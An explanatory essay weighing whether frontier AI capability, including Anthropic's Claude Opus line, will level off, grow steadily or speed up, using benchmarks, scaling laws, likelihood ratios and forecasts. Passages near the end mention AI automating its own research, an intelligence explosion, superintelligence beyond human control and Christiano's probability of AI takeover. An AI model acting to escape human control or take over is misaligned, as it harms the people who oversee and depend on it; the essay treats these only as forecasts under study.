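# Whether frontier AI models such as Claude Opus show that AI progress will continue or fizzle

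## What it would mean for AI progress to fizzle, and how evidence bears on it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write, program and answer questions have improved quickly since the early 2020s, and people who follow the field disagree about how long this will last. The dispute centers on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus line. The fizzle view is that gains in capability will soon slow to almost nothing or stop, well short of transforming society. The steady-growth view is that gains will continue at about their recent rate. The speeding-up view is that the rate is rising, mainly because AI now helps to build AI.

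The word "fizzle" entered this debate in April 2023, when the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, sketched five possible futures and gave each a joking name. In AI-Fizzle the technology "runs out of steam" fairly soon. It still takes over or improves some share of human work, but it disappoints anyone who expected a new industrial revolution. (Futurama and AI-Dystopia are the worlds in which that revolution comes, for better or for worse. In Singularia and Paperclipalypse, AI goes on improving itself without human help, and either provides for humanity or ends it.)

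Aaronson and Barak compared AI-Fizzle to nuclear power, which thrilled people at first but decades later had delivered little of what they hoped for. They considered two possible causes. Governments could hold AI back, just as many observers blame politics rather than engineering for nuclear power's record. The other possible cause is cost. If the data and computation a system needs rise steeply with each gain in performance and reliability, people may remain cheaper and more dependable in most jobs, whatever the best laboratory system can do. They attached no probabilities to any of this, and they allowed that the world could move from one scenario to another, so a fizzle need not be permanent.

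Saying that AI progress will fizzle can mean at least three things. Capability might stop rising. It might keep rising, but by less each year or at ever higher cost. Or it might rise quickly while society changes little, because firms are slow to adopt AI or the law restricts its use. One can happen without the others. The online forum LessWrong defines AI-Fizzle purely by effect, as a future in which AI never changes civilisation as much as the industrial or the computer revolution did. Under that definition, models could improve every year for decades and AI could still fizzle. Conversely, if all training stopped tomorrow, businesses would probably keep finding uses for the models they already have for years.

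*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates capability, deployment and societal transformation for much the same reason. Language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, did most of the drafting of this RAND study, and people checked it. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answer put machines that outperform humans at every task in 2047, and the full automation of labour in 2116. The study also notes that wording alone can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, which may account for some of the 69-year gap, but the rest is hard to explain away.

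What follows is mainly about whether AI capability will stop rising or rise more slowly. It covers effects on society where they are evidence of what the models can do.

### How a frontier model is made and improved

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer assembles an enormous body of text. The model starts as a network of billions of random numbers and guesses the next word or word fragment at each place in the text. A training procedure compares each guess with the actual text and adjusts the numbers to make the right answer slightly more likely. Guessing well across chemistry papers, court rulings and computer programs requires knowledge of grammar and facts and some ability to reason, so the model acquires these along the way. Barak pointed out in a comment under the 2023 post that deep learning succeeds largely because training towards a goal nobody much cares about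 produces abilities people want.

In reinforcement learning, the pretrained model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program. A scoring rule grades each attempt, for example by running tests on the program, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. Over many tasks, this turns a text predictor into a model that can work through a problem in many steps. Reinforcement learning is easiest where a computer can grade the result immediately, as in much of mathematics and programming, and harder where only an expert can tell good work from bad.

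After training, developers can also spend more on inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. A model that writes out a longer chain of reasoning, calls more tools or checks its work more often tends to do better, but costs more to run. Anthropic offers this as an "effort" setting. In *Which Claude model should you build with?*, a guide on Anthropic's blog for developers, Osmani (2026) advises customers to try adjusting the effort before they change models, but warns that more effort will not supply knowledge or skill that a model lacks.

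Anthropic organises its staff along similar lines. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees out of reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference and into alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend. How the company combines the ingredients is largely secret. *Behold Mythos!*, a deeplearning.ai review of the Anthropic models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists their size, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. So when a new model scores higher, outsiders usually cannot tell which ingredient produced the gain, or how much more improvement it can produce. Capability would level off only if all the ingredients weakened, or if some weakened faster than the others could compensate.

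### Where Claude Opus stands

In November 2025 Opus was Anthropic's top model line, and the company's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) called Opus 4.5 its flagship. A year later Opus is one step below the top. Osmani lists four generally available models, from lowest to highest price: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Osmani recommends Opus for most work and Fable for the hardest technical projects. Anthropic also offers Mythos 5.2, but only to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

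Anthropic's cheaper tier of models has tended to catch up with its more expensive one. In July 2026 Anthropic described Opus 5 as close to Fable 5 at half the price (*Introducing Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September it said Opus 5.5 was level with Fable 5.1 on most work and 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5 (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). These are the company's own claims, but outside tests also place Opus 5.5 near the front. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first, with a score of 58, when it launched the fifth version of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The index is a weighted average of results on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules.

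Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third with a score of 60, and Opus 5.5 fourth with 59. Opus had dropped because three stronger models came out, all between 9 and 17 November by the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Judging the field by Opus alone would therefore underestimate the frontier somewhat.

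Rankings this close also depend on how much computation each model may use. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the same index at maximum effort, and in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leading models tie at 62 one setting lower. On this index, one step in inference compute changes the score by as much as the gap between the first and second companies.

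Price may be better evidence than rank about whether AI progress will fizzle. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, matched the older GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Cost would make progress fizzle only if performance stayed too expensive for most uses, and the price of this level of performance fell steeply from one release to the next. This does not refute Aaronson and Barak, because the next gain could still cost far more than the last, and because a company's prices need not track its costs. But it makes a new ability's launch price weaker evidence that the ability will never be worth what it costs.

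### What makes an observation count

How far any such result should move an opinion depends on a comparison that statisticians call the likelihood ratio. For an observation E and two rival views A and B, it is

LR = P(E | A) / P(E | B),

where P(E | A) is the probability of seeing E if A is true. A ratio above 1 favours A, a ratio below 1 favours B, and a ratio close to 1 favours neither. To update, multiply the odds of A against B before the observation by the ratio. The product is the odds afterwards.

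Suppose someone thinks steady growth and a fizzle are equally likely and waits six months for the next batch of models. A new record on some index is 99% likely under steady growth and 90% likely under a fizzle, because shrinking gains are still gains and companies release a lot of models. If a record is set, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1, and confidence in steady growth rises from 50% to about 52%. Now suppose the same person had asked instead whether the record would beat the old one by at least the average margin of the past two years, which is 70% likely under steady growth and 20% likely under a fizzle. If it does, the ratio is 3.5 and confidence rises to 78%. The same models move the estimate further in the second case because the probabilities under the two views were further apart before the release.

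An event that everybody expects is weak evidence when it happens but can be strong evidence when it doesn't. If no record had been set, the ratio would have been 0.01 / 0.10, or one to ten, and confidence in steady growth would have dropped to 9%.

Real records look much like the invented one. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, for roughly a year after March 2023. No model since has led for as long, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. The top place changes hands so often that nearly everyone would have predicted one more change. Such records also add up slowly. Ten of them at a ratio of 1.1 each would multiply to about 2.6, less than the ratio for the one good question in the example. Even that figure assumes the records are independent, which they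 are not, because the models share training methods and take the same tests.

The ratio compares only two views at a time, so a result that counts against the fizzle view may not help decide between the other two. If the large margin had been 80% likely under the speeding-up view, the ratio of that view to steady growth would be 0.8 / 0.7, or 1.14. Evidence can also count against a view only if the view is specific enough to test. For example, a 2023 post that says "fairly soon" gives no date. Progress since then is strong evidence against the claim if it meant 2024, but barely any evidence against it if it meant 2035.

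Delays, like records, need careful interpretation, because a deliberate slowdown can look the same on a chart as one caused by a technical limit. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to at least January to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. If that model now arrives later than Anthropic's past releases would suggest, that is what all three views would predict, so the delay will not be evidence of a technical limit.

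### Level, rate and limit

Opus 5.5's score of 59 in November is evidence about the level of capability, meaning how well a model does on a set of tasks at a given date. One clear success can disprove a claim that no system of this kind will ever do a certain thing. But the level of one model doesn't show whether the next will be any better.

The rate is how much the level changes in a given time. Measuring it takes at least two scores on the same scale, which can be hard to get. When Artificial Analysis launched the fifth version of its index, it dropped some benchmarks, added others and revised several more, so the difference between a score on the old version and a score on the new one is a poor measure of progress. The company started a separate Progress Index to track models over time. Even within one version, GPT-6.2 Astra's five-point gain over GPT-6 Astra may not represent the same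 improvement in ability as a five-point gain lower on the scale. Partly for this reason, some researchers prefer to track the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

Telling steady growth from acceleration requires evidence that the rate of progress has changed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. If that estimate holds up, it separates the views better than a long run of records does. But it covers one company and a favourable kind of task, and it doesn't show how long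 the faster pace can last.

The limit is the level beyond which capability will not go. Nobody can read it off the scores in advance, and a little mathematics shows why. The usual curve for growth that levels off is the logistic,

C(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where L is the limit, k the early growth rate and m the date at which C reaches half of L. Long before m, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and the curve is almost exactly

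C(t) ≈ L e^(−km) × e^(kt),

which is plain exponential growth. L and m appear only in the combined factor L e^(−km), so early data cannot pull them apart. If C doubles every year at the start, a limit twice as high with a midpoint one year later produces the same early curve. So does a limit about a thousand times as high with a midpoint ten years later.

Progress that is heading for a limit is hard to distinguish from exponential growth at first. On a logistic curve, the proportional growth rate is k(1 − C/L), where C is capability, L is its limit and k is the growth rate when capability is far below that limit. By the time capability reaches a tenth of its limit, the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, which noisy test scores can easily hide. Even a visible slowdown would not prove that AI progress is fizzling. One method, such as pretraining, may be slowing just as another is about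 to take over, or scores may be levelling off because they are close to the test's maximum of 100%. Estimating the limit requires evidence besides the curve, such as how much more data, computing power and money developers can find, or a kind of task on which successive models have failed to improve.

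## The case that capability gains will level off

People who expect AI capability to level off usually argue from a specific cause rather than from past trends. For example, they argue that the training method behind the biggest gains now yields smaller ones, or that language models lack an ability that general intelligence requires.

Few skeptics expect gains to stop, and none of those cited here forecasts a permanent halt. The computer scientist Cal Newport came closest in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, which asked in August 2025 whether AI was already about as good as it would be "for a while". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and one of the industry's most persistent critics, allows in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) that models may keep improving but doubts that they will do so fast enough to justify the trillions invested. Yann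 LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work that underlies modern AI, expects language models to fall short of human-level intelligence but thinks other kinds of AI could still reach it. Stanford University's AI100 report of November 2026, written by an expert panel, predicts that developers will change their methods.

### Larger training runs buy less

In Newport's account, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were breakthroughs because OpenAI made its models larger and pretrained them on more text. Some time after GPT-4, companies kept enlarging their models but gained less from it.

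They had reason to expect more. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a deeplearning.ai article from late 2024, summarises the research they relied on. In 2020 researchers found that a language model improves predictably as its size and its training text grow. In 2022 the Chinchilla paper added a recipe: to make the best use of four times the computing power, double the size of the model and double the text. Scaling laws like these usually take the form

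loss = E + a × X^(−α),

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts text, X is the computing power spent on training, E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Take α = 0.05 as an illustration. Ten times the computing power then multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Going from a $1 million training run to a $10 million one removes 11% of it. Going from $100 million to $1 billion also removes 11% of what is left, for a hundred times the extra money.

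So returns per dollar fall even when a scaling law holds perfectly. A company can accept that for as long as it can find the money and the text. The claim that large models do worse than the law predicts is different and more worrying. The Chinchilla researchers had tested models of up to 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and had no theory to show that the pattern would continue beyond that. The loss also doesn't correspond neatly to usefulness, since a small reduction might bring a valuable new skill or nothing that a customer would notice.

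AI100 is a century-long study that publishes a report every five years. In the first of the third report's 12 takeaways, the panel credits scaling, meaning ever more data and computing power, with the chief advances of the past five years (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). The panel says scaling is now running into limits on both, which is moving the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new high-quality data is running short and that computing for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects developers to turn to smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

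The panel's view is milder than Constantin's headline, which sounds like a forecast of a fizzle. The panel's last takeaway is that, if the current pace holds, the next five years should surprise us as much as the last five did. It does not say that the pace will hold, but it clearly does not think that trouble with one ingredient is enough to show that progress will level off.

### Training that improves some skills more than others

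Newport says that around autumn 2024, companies responded to the weaker returns by beginning to turn to post-training, which refines a model after pretraining. He compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. Successive models scored higher on particular benchmarks, but he saw no more leaps as large and general as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

This has a plausible explanation. Pretraining on all kinds of text improves many skills at once, whereas reinforcement learning works best where a computer can grade the result. If most new gains come from reinforcement learning, they should cluster in mathematics and programming. Benchmarks make the clustering harder to notice because they also favour tasks a computer can grade.

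Some evidence is consistent with capability gains levelling off. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), which summarises a yearly Stanford survey of the field, reports that leading models beat the human baseline on competition mathematics, but a top model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. It also reports that productivity rose by 14% to 26% in customer support and software development, while tasks that needed more judgement showed weaker or even negative effects. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technologist Ramez Naam argued that the tasks AI can handle in OpenAI's real research had lengthened far more slowly than benchmark trends implied.

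Training on checkable tasks may still improve models at other work. A model that learns to test its own programs, for example, may also become more careful when working on a contract. Newport's case in 2025 rested largely on how people received one product and on Marcus's remark to him that he did not hear many companies call 2025 models much more useful than 2024 ones. That is weak evidence for a claim about a whole training method. Newport's explanation of how the training works is stronger, but it implies uneven progress more than an end to progress.

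### Each method has its own ceiling

A curve that will level off looks exponential at first, so a long run of rapid gains cannot rule out a limit. Applied to AI, this argument works best if overall progress is a sum of several S-shaped curves, one for each method:

C(t) = Σ L_i / (1 + e^(−k_i(t − m_i))),

where L_i, k_i and m_i are the limit, growth rate and midpoint of method i. The total can climb smoothly for years while every single method runs dry, provided that new ones arrive in time. But suppose each new method adds half as much as the one before. Then the total can never exceed twice what the first one added, however many methods follow.

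On this view, future progress depends on what has replaced larger pretraining runs and how much further those replacements can improve models. In a November 2026 interview described in Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), Marcus said that since late 2023 companies have surrounded their models with conventional programming instead of merely enlarging them, and that they do not like to admit it. The surrounding program, known as a harness, carries out the model's requests and controls what information the model receives. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness of its programming assistant, Claude Code, which runs to more than 500,000 lines. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of this code was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model makes a request and the program carries it out.

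If harnesses produced much of the recent progress, past returns to scaling are a poor guide to the future, and the easy improvements to harnesses may already have been made. But a count of lines of code doesn't measure how much a harness contributes to a system's ability. Measuring that would require running old and new models in the same harness, and then one model in several harnesses.

Running many copies of a model in parallel is another possible source of gains. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments with this and finds that more copies finish more work sooner but help much less with harder problems, where the gain shrinks quickly and may stop altogether. He cautions that the experiments are few. He is arguing against people who expect runaway self-improvement, and someone who expects steady growth could accept all of his argument. In an introduction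 to the essay, the economist Noah Smith doubts that this limit matters much while the underlying models improve at "such a steady and impressive rate".

Capability gains could also stop for lack of money. Marcus cites a reported cost of $10 billion for developing the Claude 5.5 models and argues that competition leaves little room to earn it back. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27% of it on serving the use that brings in revenue. The rest covered training, research and free users, among other things. If investors lost patience, a company could cut much of this other spending and keep its paying customers, and capability would then level off before anyone had reached a technical limit.

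### What language models may lack

LeCun argues that language models are the wrong kind of system. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* reports his view, from a podcast interview, that making them bigger will not produce human-level AI. He says a language model has a gigantic memory and is good at retrieval, but does not invent new solutions. A typical model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. A person reading 12 hours a day would need about 400,000 years to read that much. Yet he argues that a four-year-old has already taken in more raw data through sight and touch. If understanding of the world comes mainly from that kind of data, more text will not replace it.

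François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize, which tests how well AI handles unfamiliar puzzles, reached a similar conclusion in an older podcast. He called language models a dead end on the way to general intelligence and said OpenAI's success with them had set the field back five to ten years, as Afifi-Sabet recounts in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. He did not claim that the models had stopped improving, and their scores on his own benchmark have since risen considerably.

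A related argument is that language models do not learn from experience the way people do. A new employee who makes a mistake is usually a little better at the job within days. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so whatever it works out during a task is lost unless the harness saves it as a note. Notes help with facts, such as a customer's preferences, but it is less clear that they can give a model the kind of skill people acquire through practice.

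These arguments concern how far language models can go, and give little evidence of when gains will slow. A model could become a superb programmer and still lack the ability LeCun has in mind. The arguments also don't apply to other designs. As a reader pointed out under Newport's post, human brains show that some physical system can do everything people do, so a limit on language models is not a limit on AI as a whole. But the arguments still support the fizzle view if the missing ability matters for most jobs and finding a new design takes decades, because AI would fall well short of transforming society in that time.

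The claim that models only retrieve can be tested, and recent events cast doubt on it. Smith mentions OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Many people attribute the solution to a large group of AI agents working together. If mathematicians accept the proof, it will be hard to call it retrieval. Some defenders of the claim reply that benchmarks and proofs capture only shallow thinking, and that progress on deep thinking has been negligible. They may be right, but no result can support or refute their view until somebody offers a way to measure deep thinking.

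### What each argument implies by the end of 2027

The works above mostly make these arguments without deadlines, and the end of 2027 is a reasonable one. By then, another year of scores will be available, and the model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January should be on sale if the company sticks to its plan. The table restates each argument as a prediction that evidence could contradict.

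| Argument | What we should see by the end of 2027 if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining runs buy less (Newport, the AI100 panel) | Models with much larger pretraining runs beat their predecessors by less than the average margin of 2025 and 2026, at equal inference compute | A larger pretraining run alone brings a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
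| Training on checkable tasks gives narrow gains (Newport) | Scores in mathematics and programming climb while expert ratings of judgement tasks barely move | Both improve at similar rates |
| Methods run out one by one (Marcus on scaling, Naam on parallel agents) | Broad indices rise by clearly less in 2027 than in 2026 | The gain in 2027 is as large or larger |
| Language models cannot invent or learn on the job (LeCun, Chollet) | Larger models still fail where a task needs a new idea or weeks of practice | Experts repeatedly judge models' discoveries to be new, or models master unfamiliar jobs by doing them |
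| Investors will not keep paying (Marcus) | Developers cut training budgets for lack of funds | Revenue covers a growing share of rising budgets |

A complete stop in progress would look different from every row in the table. No model released in 2027 would beat the best model of 2026 by more than measurement error on any task, checkable or not. New records have been so frequent that even one such year would be striking.

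Gains could also shrink because developers choose to slow down, which would not support any of these arguments. According to Világgazdaság, OpenAI and Anthropic have both published proposals to slow the development of the most advanced models for safety reasons.

### Earlier predictions of a stall

In March 2022 Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus*. ChatGPT came out eight months later and GPT-4 four months after that, so many people treat the article as a well-known failed prediction. However, Marcus had recommended a hybrid of neural networks and hand-written rules, and he now says that harnesses are exactly that. This defence has some merit, but if any network with ordinary software around it counts as a hybrid, almost every commercial AI product confirms his view. We then can no longer use further progress to judge whether he was right that deep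 learning was hitting a wall.

*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* recounts reports from late 2024 in which anonymous employees at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told journalists that their next models were falling short. OpenAI's model, code-named Orion, matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but the finished version improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI also tried pretraining Orion on text written by AI, but found that this made it too much like earlier models. Google's next Gemini disappointed its makers despite more data and computing power. Anthropic delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, and insiders said it did not perform as well as it should have for its size and cost.

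Industry leaders disagreed about what this meant. Sam Altman of OpenAI said there was no wall. Dario Amodei of Anthropic saw no sign of levelling off but conceded that progress "could stop at any time". Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found his own laboratory, thought the age of scaling had given way to an age of discovery.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, and its next Opus model, Claude Opus 4, came out that May. The employees may well have been right about pretraining, but it was a mistake to conclude that AI as a whole was about to stall. With o1, OpenAI had already shown that a model could do better by computing for longer before it answered, and other companies took up the approach. The AI Index for 2026 recorded a jump from 60% to nearly 100% within a year on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems.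 Some of that gain may be memorization, because models had seen some of the problems in training, but a Gemini model also won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

GPT-5 set off a second round of doubt in August 2025. Many people had hoped for a leap like those to GPT-3 and GPT-4, but Newport found GPT-5 slightly better than earlier models at some things and worse at others. More than 4,000 users signed a petition to bring back the older GPT-4o, and Marcus called the new model "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". A disappointing launch is weak evidence about capability, though, because users were reacting partly to the model's manner and to years of publicity.

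Three months later Anthropic released Opus 4.5, and by November 2026 its successors and their rivals were well ahead of any model available when Newport wrote. If "a while" meant more than a year, his suggestion was wrong for programming and mathematics. It is still unsettled for work that depends on judgement, because his argument allowed for gains on tasks that a computer can mark.

### Whether past failures count against new predictions

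When someone argues that progress will stall, people who expect it to continue often reply that critics have predicted this many times and models have kept improving. They say anyone who makes the prediction again must show what is different this time.

This is fair as a demand for better arguments. Twice in two years, observers saw one source of gains weaken and inferred that the whole field was slowing, just before another source took over. Experts in the field have made similar mistakes. In a November 2026 talk announced in Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), AI100 chair Michael Wooldridge set out to explain why they had underestimated how far scaling would go. Anyone now predicting a stall should therefore explain why no other source of gains is ready to take over, not just show that the current one is weakening.

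The failure of past predictions that AI progress would stall is evidence only against the idea that gains would stop before now. It does not show that no stall will come. If capability levels off in 2028, those predictions will still have been wrong, just as they would be if progress continued for another century. The failures are equally likely in both cases, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

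They can still say something about the risk in a typical year, if we assume that the risk does not change. Start with no idea what that yearly risk is, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n years without a stall, the probability of m more is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

If the starting assumption is an average stall risk of 50% a year, four years without a stall, from 2023 to 2026, leave a 50% chance of one within the next five years. That assumption favors the fizzle view. Starting with an average risk of 10% a year (a Beta(1, 9) distribution) lowers the chance to about 28%. Neither figure is a forecast, but under either assumption, four years without a stall are too few to make the risk negligible.

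The assumption of constant risk is doubtful. Marcus's warning in 2022 concerned what neural networks could learn, and experiments repeatedly showed such warnings to be premature. The AI100 panel is concerned partly with measurable quantities, such as the amount of unused text and the price of computing. Those limits did not constrain developers in 2022 as they might in 2028, so progress in earlier years is weak evidence of how developers will fare when they do.

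## The case that gains will continue or speed up

People who expect steady growth point to past progress. The length of software task that leading models can complete, for example, doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, while developers moved from ever larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Since growth continued through those changes, they argue, anyone who predicts a break in the trend has to say what will cause it. Others accept this record but expect the rate to increase.

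### Why gains might continue at their recent rate

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argued that four sources of progress would keep producing gains through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute and the harnesses that let models act as agents on tasks with many steps. After 18 months, Todd (2026) judged in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that all four were still producing gains.

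Having four sources of progress makes a complete stop less likely. If each had a 20% chance of ceasing to produce gains in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of all four stopping in the same year would be 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. But the chance of at least one stopping would be 59%, so steady growth would depend on the others making up the loss. The sources also aren't really independent, because all four need computing power and money, and a panic among investors would hurt them all at once.

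Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira of Purdue University, who left groups of AI agents to do research for weeks, point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) that a failed test shows what one model could not do on that date, while a passed test usually means that later models can do the same and more. They write that models since 2019 have overcome such limitations within months, though they concede that the trend could still stop. This is a good reason to distrust claims that AI will never do some particular thing. It is weaker evidence about the rate of progress, because researchers tend to build tests that are slightly too hard for current models, and those are the tests the next models are most likely to pass.

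Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, expects progress to slow eventually. But according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that there was "really no evidence" of a slowdown coming within four years, and he thought another ten years of progress reasonably likely. "No evidence" is too strong, because the shortage of new high-quality text that the AI100 panel describes is some evidence, even if developers have so far found ways around it.

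### How AI could raise the rate

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. If a better model does more of this work, its successor may arrive sooner or improve by more, and can then do more of the work itself. A formula that economists use for research in general shows when such a loop speeds up. Let A be the quality of a company's AI methods and R the amount of research work that goes into improving them. Then

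growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β),

where k is a constant, λ measures how much extra research work helps, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find once researchers have made the easy ones. With a fixed human staff, R does not change, and growth slows as A rises. If AI does the research, R rises along with A. In the simplest case the two rise in proportion, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). It increases over time if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. So even full automation of AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, the runaway version of this loop. Nobody knows either number well for AI.

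The value of λ also affects how to interpret reports of productivity. It is probably below 1, because researchers compete for the same computing power. If it were 0.5, a company whose AI tools multiplied its research work by 1.7 would progress only about 1.3 times as fast. To progress 1.7 times as fast, it would need almost three times its original research work.

Christiano bases his argument for a sudden increase on mathematics, where he says AI produced more advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had. He asks what would happen if machine learning, the field that produces AI, had a similar jump. He grants that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts far more investment. The comparison makes a jump believable, but it is limited because a computer can check a formal proof quickly, whereas testing an idea for a better model often means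 training one.

The rate could also rise without AI building AI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, noted in February 2026 that teams routinely divide a project that would take one person a month, although nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people. Once agents can reliably finish tasks of about 80 hours, some might manage others and complete much longer projects with little improvement in the underlying model. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she doubts that this will work fully, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months. The limited gains in the parallel-agent experiments that Naam reviewed support her doubt.

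### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development, moved its forecasts earlier on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI with no human researchers over the world's best researchers without AI. Eli Lifland's own median for this milestone had been about 2030, according to thezvi. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

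Lifland and his colleagues were influenced most by METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI. They convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is close to 2^0.8. They then estimate the date in several ways. One extends the recent improvement in research taste (judgement about which research is worth doing) in a straight line. It gives July or September 2027, even though it assumes no further acceleration. Another extends employees' reports of how much AI helps them and gives the middle of 2028.

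The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the group's full model and deserves the least confidence. In August, even the most aggressive version of that model put the chance of an acceleration this large by November below 4%. The group responded by keeping only the simulations that matched the new figure. But when a model misses this badly, its structure may be wrong, and then the few simulations that match are a poor guide to the following year. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss but reached no firm conclusion. They also say they published in a hurry and may have made mistakes, though they doubt any would overturn the main result.

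Christiano's forecast is similar in timing but less confident. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview released on 16 November, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He means AI so much better than humans at almost everything that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling it. AI's results on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, along with the METR study, had changed his mind that autumn, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the text of his Toronto lectures, Christiano calls any probability of an AI takeover a subjective opinion. The same surely applies to his one in three, which he did not derive from a model.

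Others changed their forecasts less. thezvi, who had already expected fast progress, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. The AI researcher Ege Erdil is closer to the steady-growth view. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives such an explosion before 2029 more than a 50% chance. Their disagreement about the period before 2029 is smaller than it sounds, because a single observation that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming than if it isn't would take Erdil from 20% to 50%.

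Some of these forecasts moved together because they rest on the same METR report, so they don't independently confirm its findings. The forecasters also belong to a small circle. Mother Jones notes that Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano. The magazine adds that Anthropic withheld the most important data in METR's report, so outsiders cannot check the figure that prompted the revisions.

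### What would separate steady growth from acceleration

Suppose a broad index rose 10 points in 2025 and 20 in 2026, with the tests unchanged. Another 20 points in 2027 would fit steady growth at a new, higher rate. Researchers' adoption of AI tools could have raised the rate once without starting a feedback loop. If such a loop is speeding up progress, the index should rise by clearly more than 20 points in 2027, and spending alone should not account for the difference.

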